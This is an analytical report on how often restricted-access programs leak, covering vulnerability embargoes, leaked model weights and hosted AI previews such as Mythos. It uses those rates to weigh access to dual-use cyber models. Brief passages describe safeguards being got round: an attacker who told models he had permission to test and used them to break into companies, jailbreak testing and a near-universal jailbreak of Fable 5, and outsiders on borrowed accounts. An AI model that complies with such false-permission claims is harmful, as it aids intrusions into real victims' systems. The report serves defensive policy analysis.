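Anthropic exempts some approved security customers from its 30-day data retention. Those who already had an agreement that it would store none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2, the current restricted model. Anthropic plans to replace this exemption with automated monitoring of data that stays on the customer's own machines. Customers have good reason to want their requests kept off Anthropic's systems, since the requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems and an intruder could steal stored copies. But if someone reports a leak two weeks after it began, as happened with Mythos Preview, Anthropic will have no stored conversations from those customers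 to search.

### OpenAI's restricted models

In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, its security program, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI describes the program as a framework based on identity and trust. Its tiers range from ordinary users who want to secure their own code to organisations that protect many others.

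OpenAI later tightened its account rules. SecurityBrief UK reported that individuals who use the most permissive models must switch on extra account security, while organisations can instead confirm that their staff log in by a phishing-resistant method. These rules make accounts harder to take over, but they do little about a user who runs requests for a friend or a contractor who has more access than they should.

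The preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 was much smaller. At the government's request, OpenAI started with partners whose names it had shared with officials, an arrangement it described as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Some of the partners were to reach the model through Amazon's cloud platform. Mythos Preview was also available through three cloud companies, in addition to Anthropic itself. Each extra route is convenient for customers but adds another company's accounts and staff that have to be secure.

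In November OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a model trained to find and repair flaws while staying within limits set by the user. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI invites security teams to apply through its Daybreak program. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use the model at first. Training the model to respect limits is a measure against misuse, but it doesn't protect against a leak, because an outsider on a borrowed account can set the limits too.

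No leak from any of these OpenAI programs seems to have become public by early December 2026.

| Hosted preview | People or organisations with access | Known leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before release, 2022–23 | More than 50 outside experts and some early customers | None reported |
| Sora, 2024 | Hundreds of artists and other testers | One, admitted |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, 2026 | At least 52 organisations, later about 200 | One strongly suspected, one weakly |
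| Trusted Access for Cyber, 2026 | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 2026 | 20 organisations | None reported |
| GPT‑6 Cyber, from November 2026 | A small number of customers | None reported |

### Why silence is hard to read

"None reported" may mean that nothing leaked, that the provider did not notice, or that it noticed and told nobody. Members of the distributors' mailing lists must disclose leaks at least to one another, but AI developers have few such duties. California's SB 53, one of the first laws to make them report serious incidents, covers unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury. It does not require a developer to report that an outsider used a hosted model for two weeks.

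The forum group's claim to have used other unreleased models is the best evidence that leaks can stay hidden. If the claim is true, no one outside the group knew until its members mentioned it in connection with Mythos. Both of the best-documented leaks of hosted access also came to light because the people responsible wanted publicity, which a criminal or a spy agency would have avoided. The artists published an open letter, and the forum group gave a journalist a demonstration.

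A lack of reported leaks is stronger evidence that nothing leaked for some programs than for others. Thousands of people used OpenAI's security program for at least seven months, so there were many opportunities for a leak. But some of its models differed from the public ones mainly in refusing fewer requests, so a leaker had less to offer and a journalist had less to write about. GPT‑6 Cyber had been available for only a month, which may be too short for a leak to come to light. The reported access to Mythos Preview took two weeks to become public, even though the group involved was willing to talk.

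Comparing the two kinds of access is not very informative. Four of the six limited weight releases described above leaked, and the other two are not known to have leaked. Of the six hosted previews, one leaked for certain, and a second leak, in the Mythos case, is strongly suspected. Counting both hosted cases, the exact 95% intervals for the leak rate are 22% to 96% for weights and 4% to 78% for hosted access. If the two kinds were equally likely to leak, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time. The sample also covers only the best-known programs, and AI companies run many others that never make the news.

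Developers can withdraw a model more easily when its weights haven't been copied. OpenAI closed Sora within three hours, and Anthropic could switch off every copy of Mythos 5 on the evening it received the government's order, but people can still download the first LLaMA.

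## How the leak rate changes with participants and value

Leaks are presumably more likely when more people have access and when the secret is more valuable. David Lindner, the security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about Mythos Preview, made the point about access when he called a leak nearly inevitable with thousands of users. The programs in the table differ enough in size and value for a rough test of both claims.

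Figures with a question mark are guesses based on an assumed four people per Linux distributor, ten per company in MAPP (Microsoft's early-warning program) and 40 per organisation using Mythos. The value entries are judgements.

| Program | Organisations | People | Duration | Value to an outsider | Access | Route of leak | Outcome and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux distributors' lists, 2024–26 | 25 | 100? | 34 months, about a week per flaw | Mostly low, sometimes very high | Copy | Recipient shipped a fix early | One admitted leak (PHP), possibly from outside the lists |
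| MAPP, 2008–26 | 45 to 81 | 650? | 18 years | Mostly low, sometimes very high | Copy | Member company | One admitted leak, two suspected |
| CERT/CC's VINCE (CUPS report), 2024 | Not public | 50? | Weeks? | High | Copy | Unknown | One confirmed leak |
| Trenchant, 2022–25 | 1 | 50? | 3 years | Very high | Copy | General manager | One confirmed leak |
| Nintendo test, 2024 | None | Up to 10,000 | 2 weeks | Low | Copy | Testers | Footage posted, no known leak of the software |
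| Oscar screeners, 2017 | None | 10,000? | 3 months? | Low | Copy | Mostly unknown | 14 confirmed leaks |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Not public | About 1,000 | 12 days | Low | Copy | Unknown | One confirmed leak |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Not public | Not public | 7 days | Moderate | Copy | Unknown | One confirmed leak |
| Miqu, 2023–24 | 5? | 50? | At most 4 months | Moderate | Copy | Customer's employee | One confirmed leak |
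| Sora, 2024 | None | 300? | 9 months | Low | Hosted | Testers | One admitted leak |
| Mythos models, 2026 | 52, later about 200 | 2,000?, later 8,000? | 9 months | High | Hosted | Contractor, reportedly | One strongly suspected leak, one weakly |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, 2026 | Hundreds of teams | 2,000? | At least 7 months | Moderate | Hosted | None known | No reported leak |

### The PHP embargo

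The embargo on two PHP flaws ended a day early in October 2026. Openwall's table lists no reason, but the PHP project's backers have blamed a recipient. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker without an account run code on a web server, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports the foundation's accusation against Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software packages. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes before the embargo lifted. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard was wrong to ship early.

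Lorenc did not deny the early shipping and defended it, so the case counts as an admitted leak. Its severity is "details known" because anyone with the fixed packages could compare them with the old ones. Chainguard was not on Openwall's membership list in May 2025, so it may not have learned of the flaws through the mailing lists. If it did, the distributors' record since January 2024 is one leak in 274 reports, or 0.4%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.01% to 2.0%.

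Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the fixes for two critical flaws came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was two days before the distributors' lists received the report. If the attempt used these flaws, the lists can't have been the source, and the attacker either found the flaws independently or learned of them from an earlier leak.

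### Testing proportional growth

If the risk of a leak is proportional to the number of participants, every program should have roughly the same number of leaks per person-year. Among the programs that leaked, only Stable Diffusion has both a published headcount and a known duration, so most of the person-year figures below are based on the guesses in the first table. Someone who holds several secrets at the same time counts as one person.

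| Program | Person-years | Leaks | Leaks per 1,000 person-years | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 33 | 1 | 30 | 0.8 to 170 |
| Oscar screeners, 2017 | 2,500? | 14 | 5.6 | 3.1 to 9.4 |
| Sora | 225? | 1 | 4.4 | 0.1 to 25 |
| Distributors' lists | 280? | 1 | 3.5 | 0.1 to 20 |
| Mythos models | 4,500? | 1 (suspected) | 0.2 | 0.01 to 1.2 |
| MAPP | 11,800? | 1 | 0.08 | 0.002 to 0.5 |
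| Trusted Access for Cyber | 1,200? | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.2 |

The highest rate is about 360 times the lowest rate above zero, a difference of two and a half orders of magnitude. Including Grimes's rate of four leaks per million people per year widens the range to nearly four orders. The intervals account for chance but not for wrong guesses, such as how many people at each MAPP company had access. But even if that number were two instead of ten, Stable Diffusion's rate would still be about 70 times MAPP's.

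No single leak rate gives sensible predictions across that span. At Stable Diffusion's rate, MAPP would have leaked about 360 times in 18 years. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but at four leaks per million people per year, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years. At Stable Diffusion's rate, the same group would have an even chance of keeping it for eight days.

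Selection explains some of the spread in leak rates, because Stable Diffusion is in the table partly because it leaked, while MAPP would have been worth studying either way. But selection probably doesn't explain all of it. If MAPP's rate applied everywhere, only about one in 360 similar previews would leak. Developers have probably run far fewer than 360 limited releases of model weights for each one that leaked, and four of the six best-known ones leaked.

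A program whose size changes would be a better test because its other features change less. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June 2026, and the strongly suspected leak came in April. About 10% of the program's organisation-time (the number of organisations multiplied by time) up to early December fell before the expansion. If the leak rate were proportional to the number of organisations, a single leak would therefore have had about a one-in-ten chance of coming before the expansion. This is slight evidence against proportional growth, but it is one event, and Anthropic required the later organisations to meet security conditions.

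Film screeners are stronger evidence that something other than the number of participants affects leaks. Studios kept sending screeners to thousands of awards voters, but the number that leaked fell from 14 in 2017 to none in 2023.

OpenStack, the cloud-computing project, seems to give far more organisations advance notice of its flaws than other projects do. In *Proposal*, Stanley (2026) wrote about projects whose disclosures he helps to coordinate. Another message in the same oss-security thread describes advance notice going to about 100 organisations in addition to the distributors' list. If that message refers to OpenStack, which seems likely, OpenStack's reports reach about five times as many organisations as those of most other projects.

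None of OpenStack's 29 embargoes in 2026 ended early, although they lasted 10.6 days on average, compared with 8.1 for other projects. This is only weak evidence against proportional growth, because the PHP case was the only known leak among the other 110 reports, a rate of about 0.9%. Even if OpenStack's rate were five times as high, at 4.5% per report, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of its 29 reports leaked.

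### Organisations, suppliers and shared systems

Leak rates are better measured per organisation than per person, if only because providers publish the number of organisations. If suspected leaks are counted, MAPP had three in about 1,180 organisation-years (0.25% a year), the distributors' lists had one in 71 (1.4%) and the Mythos program had one strongly suspected leak in about 113 (0.9%). The highest of these rates is six times the lowest. Per person, the highest is 16 times the lowest, though some of the extra spread may come from the guessed headcounts.

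The same leak rate per organisation could fit all three programs. Together they had five leaks in about 1,370 organisation-years, or 0.37% a year (exact 95% interval 0.12% to 0.85%). Only two of the five leaks are admitted, and counting those alone gives 0.15% a year. With so few leaks, quite different rates for each program would also fit, so the true rates may not be equal.

Counting participating organisations still leaves out many leaks. Film screeners aside, 13 of the confirmed or admitted leaks described so far have a known route:

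| Route | Leaks |
|---|---|
| Recipients or their companies | DPTech, Chainguard, Mainsoft, Mac OS X Tiger, Miqu, Sora |
| The owner's own staff | Vault 7, Trenchant, Windows 8 |
| Intruders in a central system | Hacking Team, vendor-sec, Half-Life 2, NovelAI |

Admitting fewer outsiders would have done little to prevent the seven leaks that came through staff or intruders. These are famous cases, so the proportions may not hold for leaks in general. But they fit a model in which the provider's own staff and systems add the same risk however many people participate, so doubling the participants less than doubles the total risk.

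Lindner is therefore right about the direction if the new participants bring new computers, managers or suppliers. Adding a tenth analyst at one bank probably matters much less than adding a second bank.

### How value affects the rate

Outsiders will pay more or work harder to get something valuable, but owners respond by admitting fewer people and checking them more carefully. Suppose that a game tester has a 0.05% chance of leaking each year, and that someone with access to an expensive exploit is ten times as likely to leak. A game with 3,000 testers then has a 78% chance of a leak within a year, while an exploit known to 20 people has a 10% chance. An analyst who compared only these two programs would conclude that greater value makes a leak less likely. These figures are invented, but real programs also tend to share more valuable secrets with fewer people.

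A comparison within one program avoids much of this confusion. Members of the distributors' lists handle all flaws under the same rules, so differences in vetting can't explain any difference in leak rate between flaws. Flaws in the Linux kernel are among the most valuable they see, because whoever controls the kernel controls the whole machine.

| Reports in 2026 | Embargoes | Ended early | Share |
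|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| Other software | 122 | 3 | 2.5% |

The counts come from Openwall's table. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. That is suggestive but well short of the usual standard of 5% or less. Adding the 2024 and 2025 reports from Openwall's earlier tables changes the figures to two of 27 and four of 247, and the probability is still about 11%.

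Even that may overstate the evidence. The two kernel cases, Dirty Frag and the ptrace flaw, are closer to one event than two, and counting them as one raises the probability to about 0.4. Neither was a leak from the lists. The only known leak, of the PHP flaws, is in the other group, so counting only leaks gives none in 17 kernel reports and one in 122 others.

The kernel comparison therefore mostly measures outside attention. Researchers read kernel changes closely because kernel flaws are valuable, and kernel developers often publish fixes before the embargo ends. A flaw's value might well have the same effect on other closely watched software, but nothing here suggests that it made any distributor less trustworthy.

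People with good intentions can also break an embargo because the information is valuable. The PHP flaws were dangerous enough that Chainguard decided its customers should have the fixes at once. A company would be unlikely to risk its reputation to ship a minor fix two days early. The more severe a flaw is, the more it attracts thieves and the harder it is to justify making customers wait.

There is little evidence that a hosted model's value increases its misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was a case of illicit distillation (training an imitation on the model's answers). The count may be low because restrictions and safeguards worked, or because the most capable attackers escaped notice. These models were also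 available for only part of the period.

### Other predictors, roughly from strongest to weakest

Ease of copying is the most useful predictor of how bad a leak will be. Stable Diffusion's many hosted testers, for example, had no weights to leak. It is less clear whether easy copying also makes leaks more frequent. The difference between the known leak records of previews that gave out weights and those that were hosted could easily be due to chance, and people can share an account as casually as a file. Trenchant's isolated network made copying harder, but its general manager, Peter Williams, still stole its tools.

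**Public clues** predict early endings better than leaks. Public fixes led to both kernel exploits, and the CUPS leak and the reported access to Mythos Preview each came soon after an announcement. But most clues go unnoticed until a skilled person has a reason to look, and at least 19 of the distributors' embargoes in 2024 and 2025 held even though the flaw had already appeared elsewhere in some form.

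**Contractors and suppliers** add people the provider may not think of as participants. They were reportedly the route to Mythos and may have been the route to many film screeners. Citing Mythos, Lindner advised companies to limit who can reach their most vital systems. But almost every large company uses contractors, including those that haven't had leaks, and nobody has compared leak rates with and without them. The owners' own employees caused some of the worst losses, including Vault 7 and Trenchant.

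**Duration** must matter to some extent, because a shorter program leaves less time for leaks. Williams sold tools for three years and would have stolen fewer with a shorter period of access. But many leaks happen early. LLaMA leaked after seven days, and all five embargoes that ended early in 2026 did so within two days of reaching the distributors. The risk probably peaks when people first get access or first hear of the product, then falls to a lower level that persists. If so, cutting a two-year program to one year would remove less than half of the risk.

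**Grievance** explains a few leaks well. The Sora artists objected to unpaid work, and Alex Kibkalo leaked Windows 8 updates after a poor performance review. A grievance can also affect many participants at once, as it did with Sora, so their chances of leaking are not independent. But it is a weak basis for choosing participants, because most people with a bad review leak nothing, and Williams seems to have wanted money. A provider can prevent more leaks by treating testers fairly than by guessing who is resentful.

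**The chance of being identified** comes last because the evidence for it is mostly about how people leak rather than whether they do. Battlefield testers and Williams tried to hide their identities, probably because they feared being caught, but they leaked anyway. Nearly all the screeners checked in 2004 leaked, although studios could trace the copies. The Sora artists wanted the public to know what they had done. Nobody can count the people whom marked copies have already deterred, so a randomized trial of marking could move this predictor up the list.

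### Estimated ranges for three types of program

The ranges below are judgements informed by the records, not confidence intervals. They cover confirmed, admitted and undetected leaks, including unauthorised use of a hosted product, but exclude independent rediscovery.

| Type | Example | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Small and brief | 20 professional organisations for two weeks | 0.1% to 2% |
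| Large and long | 200 organisations for two years | 25% to 95% |
| Small but very valuable | One company's exploit collection for five years | 0.5% to 25% |

In the small, brief program, the 20 organisations add up to about 0.8 organisation-years. At the combined yearly rate of 0.12% to 0.85% per organisation, the chance of a leak is 0.1% to 0.7%. The higher limit of 2% comes from the distributors' record of one leak in 274 reports. It also leaves some room for leaks clustering in the first days, which a yearly rate would spread too evenly.

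This range does not apply to previews that attract enthusiasts, such as Stable Diffusion's. It also covers only leaks, and embargoes can fail in other ways. Counting all causes, six of the distributors' 274 embargoes ended early, so a planner who only needs the date to hold should expect failure about 1% to 5% of the time. Openwall could narrow the range for leaks by publishing its number of subscribers and the leak notices that members must send one another.

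The large program accumulates 400 organisation-years, which gives it a 38% to 97% chance of a leak at the combined rate. Scaling MAPP's record of one admitted leak from about 65 companies to 200 gives a lower chance of 29% over two years, or 64% if both suspected leaks were also real. The estimate's lower end is 25% because the risk may grow more slowly than the number of organisations.

Microsoft could narrow this range by publishing what it found about the Exchange and SharePoint attacks. AI companies could help by reporting how many people use each restricted model, how often they detect borrowed accounts and how many of those cases they confirm. A count of organisations alone would not show whether a program's risk comes from its members, its contractors or the provider's own systems.

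The range for the exploit collection is the least certain, because nobody knows how many such collections exist. If 500 organisations held serious collections, the four known losses in ten years imply that each had a 0.4% chance of losing its collection over five years. If only 20 did, and owners notice just one theft in three, the chance is 6% a year, or 26% over five years. The two organisation counts and the share of thefts noticed are guesses.

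If three companies each hold a copy of the same exploit, the risk for that exploit is up to three times as high. Better security could put a careful company well below the range, but outsiders can't verify that, and Trenchant's tools leaked even though they were on an isolated network. Governments that buy exploits are in the best position to improve the estimate. They could require every supplier to confidentially report thefts and the number of people who can copy its tools, then publish the totals without naming anyone.

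## What leak rates imply for restricting dual-use models

A developer that restricts a dual-use model is deciding who uses it first, because other developers will probably build something similar soon. Anthropic describes Project Glasswing as giving defenders "a head start", and according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), early access gave them time to find and fix flaws before comparable models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

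If the purpose is a head start, the program succeeds to the extent that it prevents harm before the ability becomes widely available, which doesn't require perfect secrecy. A leak in the first week could do a great deal of damage, but it would do little if it came a week before the public got an equally capable model. A program that never leaks can still fail if its participants find thousands of flaws and repair few of them.

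### When to admit another organisation

Each new participant can prevent some harm but may also leak. A developer should therefore keep admitting organisations as long as:

expected defensive benefit > added chance of a leak × harm a leak would do in the time that remains

The benefit is the harm that the organisation would prevent with the restricted model but not with a public one. Defenders can already do a lot with public models. CyberScoop reports that they patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the public model Claude Opus 4.8.

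An estimate of the expected harm from leaks should use the added chance of a leak, not the program's average, and count only harm that outsiders could not have done with the models they already have.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The head start has six months left. Giving an organisation the model would prevent $500,000 of harm. The organisation has a 0.4% chance per year of leaking, close to the combined rate for the distributors' lists, MAPP and the Mythos program, so giving it access adds a 0.2% chance of a leak over the six months. Each month of use by outsiders would do $300 million of harm on average, including later attacks that use flaws found during that month. The average accounts for outsiders who only look around and do no harm.

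| | Hosted access | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a leak | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Average time outsiders have the model | 6 days | 3 months |
| Average harm from a leak | $60 million | $900 million |
| Expected cost of admitting the organisation | $120,000 | $1.8 million |
| Expected benefit | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Decision | Admit | Refuse |

The three-month figure for copied weights is half of the time remaining, because a leak could happen at any point during that time. The six-day figure for hosted access is how long the provider takes to notice the outsiders and shut them out.

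Uncertainty about the leak rate doesn't change either decision. The 95% range for those three programs is 0.12% to 0.85% a year, which gives a cost of $36,000 to $255,000 for hosted access and $540,000 to $3.8 million for weights. The decisions depend more on the monthly harm, and nobody has a good estimate of it. The developer should refuse the organisation even hosted access if that harm is above $1.25 billion a month, and could hand over the weights if it is below about $83 million. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, so an extra $300 million a month would increase it by 0.7%.

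Hosting is this much safer only if the provider notices outsiders quickly. If the provider took 60 days instead of six, the expected cost would rise to about $1 million, and the developer should refuse.

The decision can also change as the head start runs out. With one month left instead of six, the expected cost of handing over weights falls to $50,000, because a leak is less likely and would do harm for two weeks on average instead of three months. If the benefit is spread evenly over time, it falls to about $83,000, which is more than the expected cost, so the organisation now qualifies. In practice, an organisation that joins a month before the end might not finish a single repair in time, so its benefit could be close to zero.

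Once a model has leaked, a second leak to the same attackers does almost no further harm, so there is less risk in admitting more defenders. If China had already broken into Mythos, as David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic had less reason to keep other defenders out, although it could still hope to keep the model from criminals.

### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. The partners therefore had a nine-week head start, plus any use they had made of the model before the announcement. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months before the release. On 2 June it still wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed strong enough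 safeguards, but a week later it judged its own ready. A partner planning its repairs that spring would have had little warning of the public release.

Nine weeks understates the head start in hacking ability, though, because Fable 5's safeguards pass cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks when testers didn't try to evade the safeguards.

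A better measure is the time until attackers can get a similar model without working safeguards. Such a model is usually open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. Writing for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Lee and Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

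In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Long attacks are closer to what defenders fear, but AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

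Open-weight models trail closed ones by less time in general ability than in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives 93 days for the best open-weight model in December. A developer that relied on those figures would underestimate its head start in cybersecurity. An open-weight model that matches an older closed model in cybersecurity can still be far behind the newest ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

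The head start that began with Mythos Preview seems to have lasted about seven months, from Anthropic's announcement in April to November, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, so the result doesn't show that they are equal at everything.

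How long a head start lasts also depends on outsiders' choices. Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the previous Kimi model solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only a small part of the improvement, and the next developer may not make any cuts.

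#### What secrecy can add

A seven-month head start limits how much secrecy can achieve. A leak of the weights at a random moment would shorten it by three and a half months on average. If better security cut the chance of such a leak from 20% to 10%, the expected gain would be about 11 days. For a hosted model, where a leak might last two weeks, the expected gain would be less than a day and a half. The better security is worth having if it is cheap, but getting repairs to users two weeks sooner would probably be worth more.

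Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term because defenders could not patch fast enough. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A flaw that a partner finds in the sixth month may therefore still be exploitable when the head start ends.

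### Who should get access

The most cautious option is to let only the developer's own staff use the model and have them report the software flaws they find. Before Project Glasswing began, Anthropic's staff had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

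Internal use avoids leaks through partners but not through staff or intruders, who caused seven of the 13 leaks with a known route. Internal use also leaves most of the world's software unchecked. A developer can scan public code but not a bank's private code, and it can't install a fix in somebody else's product. Every report has to pass through one company's staff. Internal use therefore makes the most sense in the first weeks, when the developer is still learning what the model can do and a leak would do the most harm.

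#### A few large partners

Anthropic began Project Glasswing with the makers of operating systems, browsers, chips and cloud services. When one of these companies fixes a flaw, everyone who uses its products benefits without having access to the model. Anthropic made a similar argument for the roughly 150 organisations it invited in June, estimating that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Such partners easily pass the decision rule's test, because each adds a very large benefit but only one organisation's leak risk.

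Critics object more to the power that restricted access gives AI companies than to the security argument for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. It also says that selective access lets the companies sell their most capable models while keeping dangerous abilities away from the public. A security company with early access can build products that its rivals can't match, and the developer that chose it also profits. Lindner worried that smaller companies might not keep up with attackers who use AI, and these companies are the least likely to get access when it goes to large partners.

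Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could publish its reasons for admitting or refusing an applicant, which would partly answer the objection about power. But seven months may not be enough time to set one up.

#### Many verified defenders

Large partners can't check how a hospital has set up its network, so there is a strong case for giving the model to anyone who can prove they have systems to defend. Providers need to check who users are instead of what they request, because honest and criminal security work can look identical. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who used two older commercial models to break into at least 14 companies after telling the models he had permission to test them. In more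 than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of only ten requests.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets different requirements for each tier of access. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, by showing a government photo ID. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission can apply for the second tier if they have evidence such as professional certificates or a record of finding flaws. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for the third tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids.

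Leaks are hard to prevent with many participants, and Anthropic expects that there could eventually be hundreds of thousands. At the combined rate of 0.37% a year, 100,000 organisations would leak about 370 times a year. If each leak lasted six days, about six groups of outsiders would have access at any moment. A program of this size can't keep its model from outsiders, so it has to end each leak quickly and, as Anthropic's tiers do, give most participants only the abilities they need.

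A middle option is to give people the model's results without access to the model itself. Since August, Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and suggest repairs, but customers can't instruct the model themselves. An outsider who borrowed an account could scan code but couldn't ask for a working attack. The scan results could still help an attacker who had somebody else's private code, so this option reduces the harm from a leak but doesn't eliminate it.

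#### Everyone, with safeguards

With general release, nobody has to guess who the important defenders are. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most people could use nearly everything the model offers. An outside partner tried single harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a reward program produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely, not to make them impossible.

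This position looks stronger when open-weight models are nearly as capable as restricted ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that a safety organisation set it. Withholding a better-protected model achieves less when attackers can download one like GLM-5.2.

AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short test before the release, and the US government ordered access suspended three days after the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to a narrow jailbreak that revealed only minor flaws, and argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases. Either way, the episode made general release look less dependable for defenders. The safeguards also block much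 of the work that defenders most want to do, because the same request can serve an attack. General release is therefore a poor substitute for a verified program during the head start, but the two work well together.

#### The argument that restriction is futile

Uren thinks the debate is beside the point because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5. He is probably right that such models will become widely available, and by November an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. But the best open-weight models were months behind when he wrote in June, so restricting access could still provide a temporary head start.

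His Ethiopian example weakens the case for restriction in another way. If ordinary hacking needs only an older model, restricting the newest one prevents only the attacks that can't be done with older models. The decision rule should then use a lower harm figure, which favours admitting more defenders.

### Design choices

Hosting is the best-supported design choice because the provider can still improve the safeguards or withdraw access after a leak. In the example above, hosting was worthwhile even though both kinds of access were equally likely to leak.

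Hosting works best if the provider can withdraw access only from the people who should lose it, but in June Anthropic had to shut out defenders too. A withdrawal plan should therefore set out who can order a shutdown, how to cut off one organisation or supplier without the rest, and what defenders will use in the meantime. Anthropic has the authority to narrow or withdraw access to the Cyber Verification Program at any time, but it may not have the means to cut off only the intended users. A provider could test this by rehearsing a partial shutdown.

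Individual accounts let a provider cut off one person without cutting off everyone else. If ten people share a login, the provider can't tell which of them let in an outsider, and must cut off all ten. Even with individual accounts, as with traceable copies, the provider may blame the wrong person. In the lowest tier of Anthropic's program, keys that let software use the model expire after at most seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, that tier allows no such keys. The second tier allows up to 75 people per organisation and the third up to 25. These caps are a plausible safeguard but untested, and they may help less than expected if the risk depends mainly on the number of organisations.

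A provider's suppliers need the same rules as program participants. Customers in Anthropic's program can't pass access on to outside testers, who must apply themselves. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate approval, and the clients usually see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. These rules cover customers, but the outsiders who reportedly used Mythos Preview came in through a contractor working for Anthropic. The provider's own evaluators and data companies should therefore also have separate accounts and time-limited access to only the models they are testing. One reported case is weak evidence, but these limits do little harm because they don't keep out any defenders.

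Monitoring matters because the harm from a hosted leak depends on how long the leak lasts. Anthropic retains data for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, and logs every time an employee looks at the data. Nobody outside the company knows how many borrowed accounts it notices or how quickly. A provider could measure this by having volunteers at partner organisations lend their accounts to colleagues without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught all of 30 such staged leaks, the provider could be 95% confident of missing no more than about 10% of similar ones. Real outsiders may be more careful than volunteers, so the provider could miss a larger share of real leaks.

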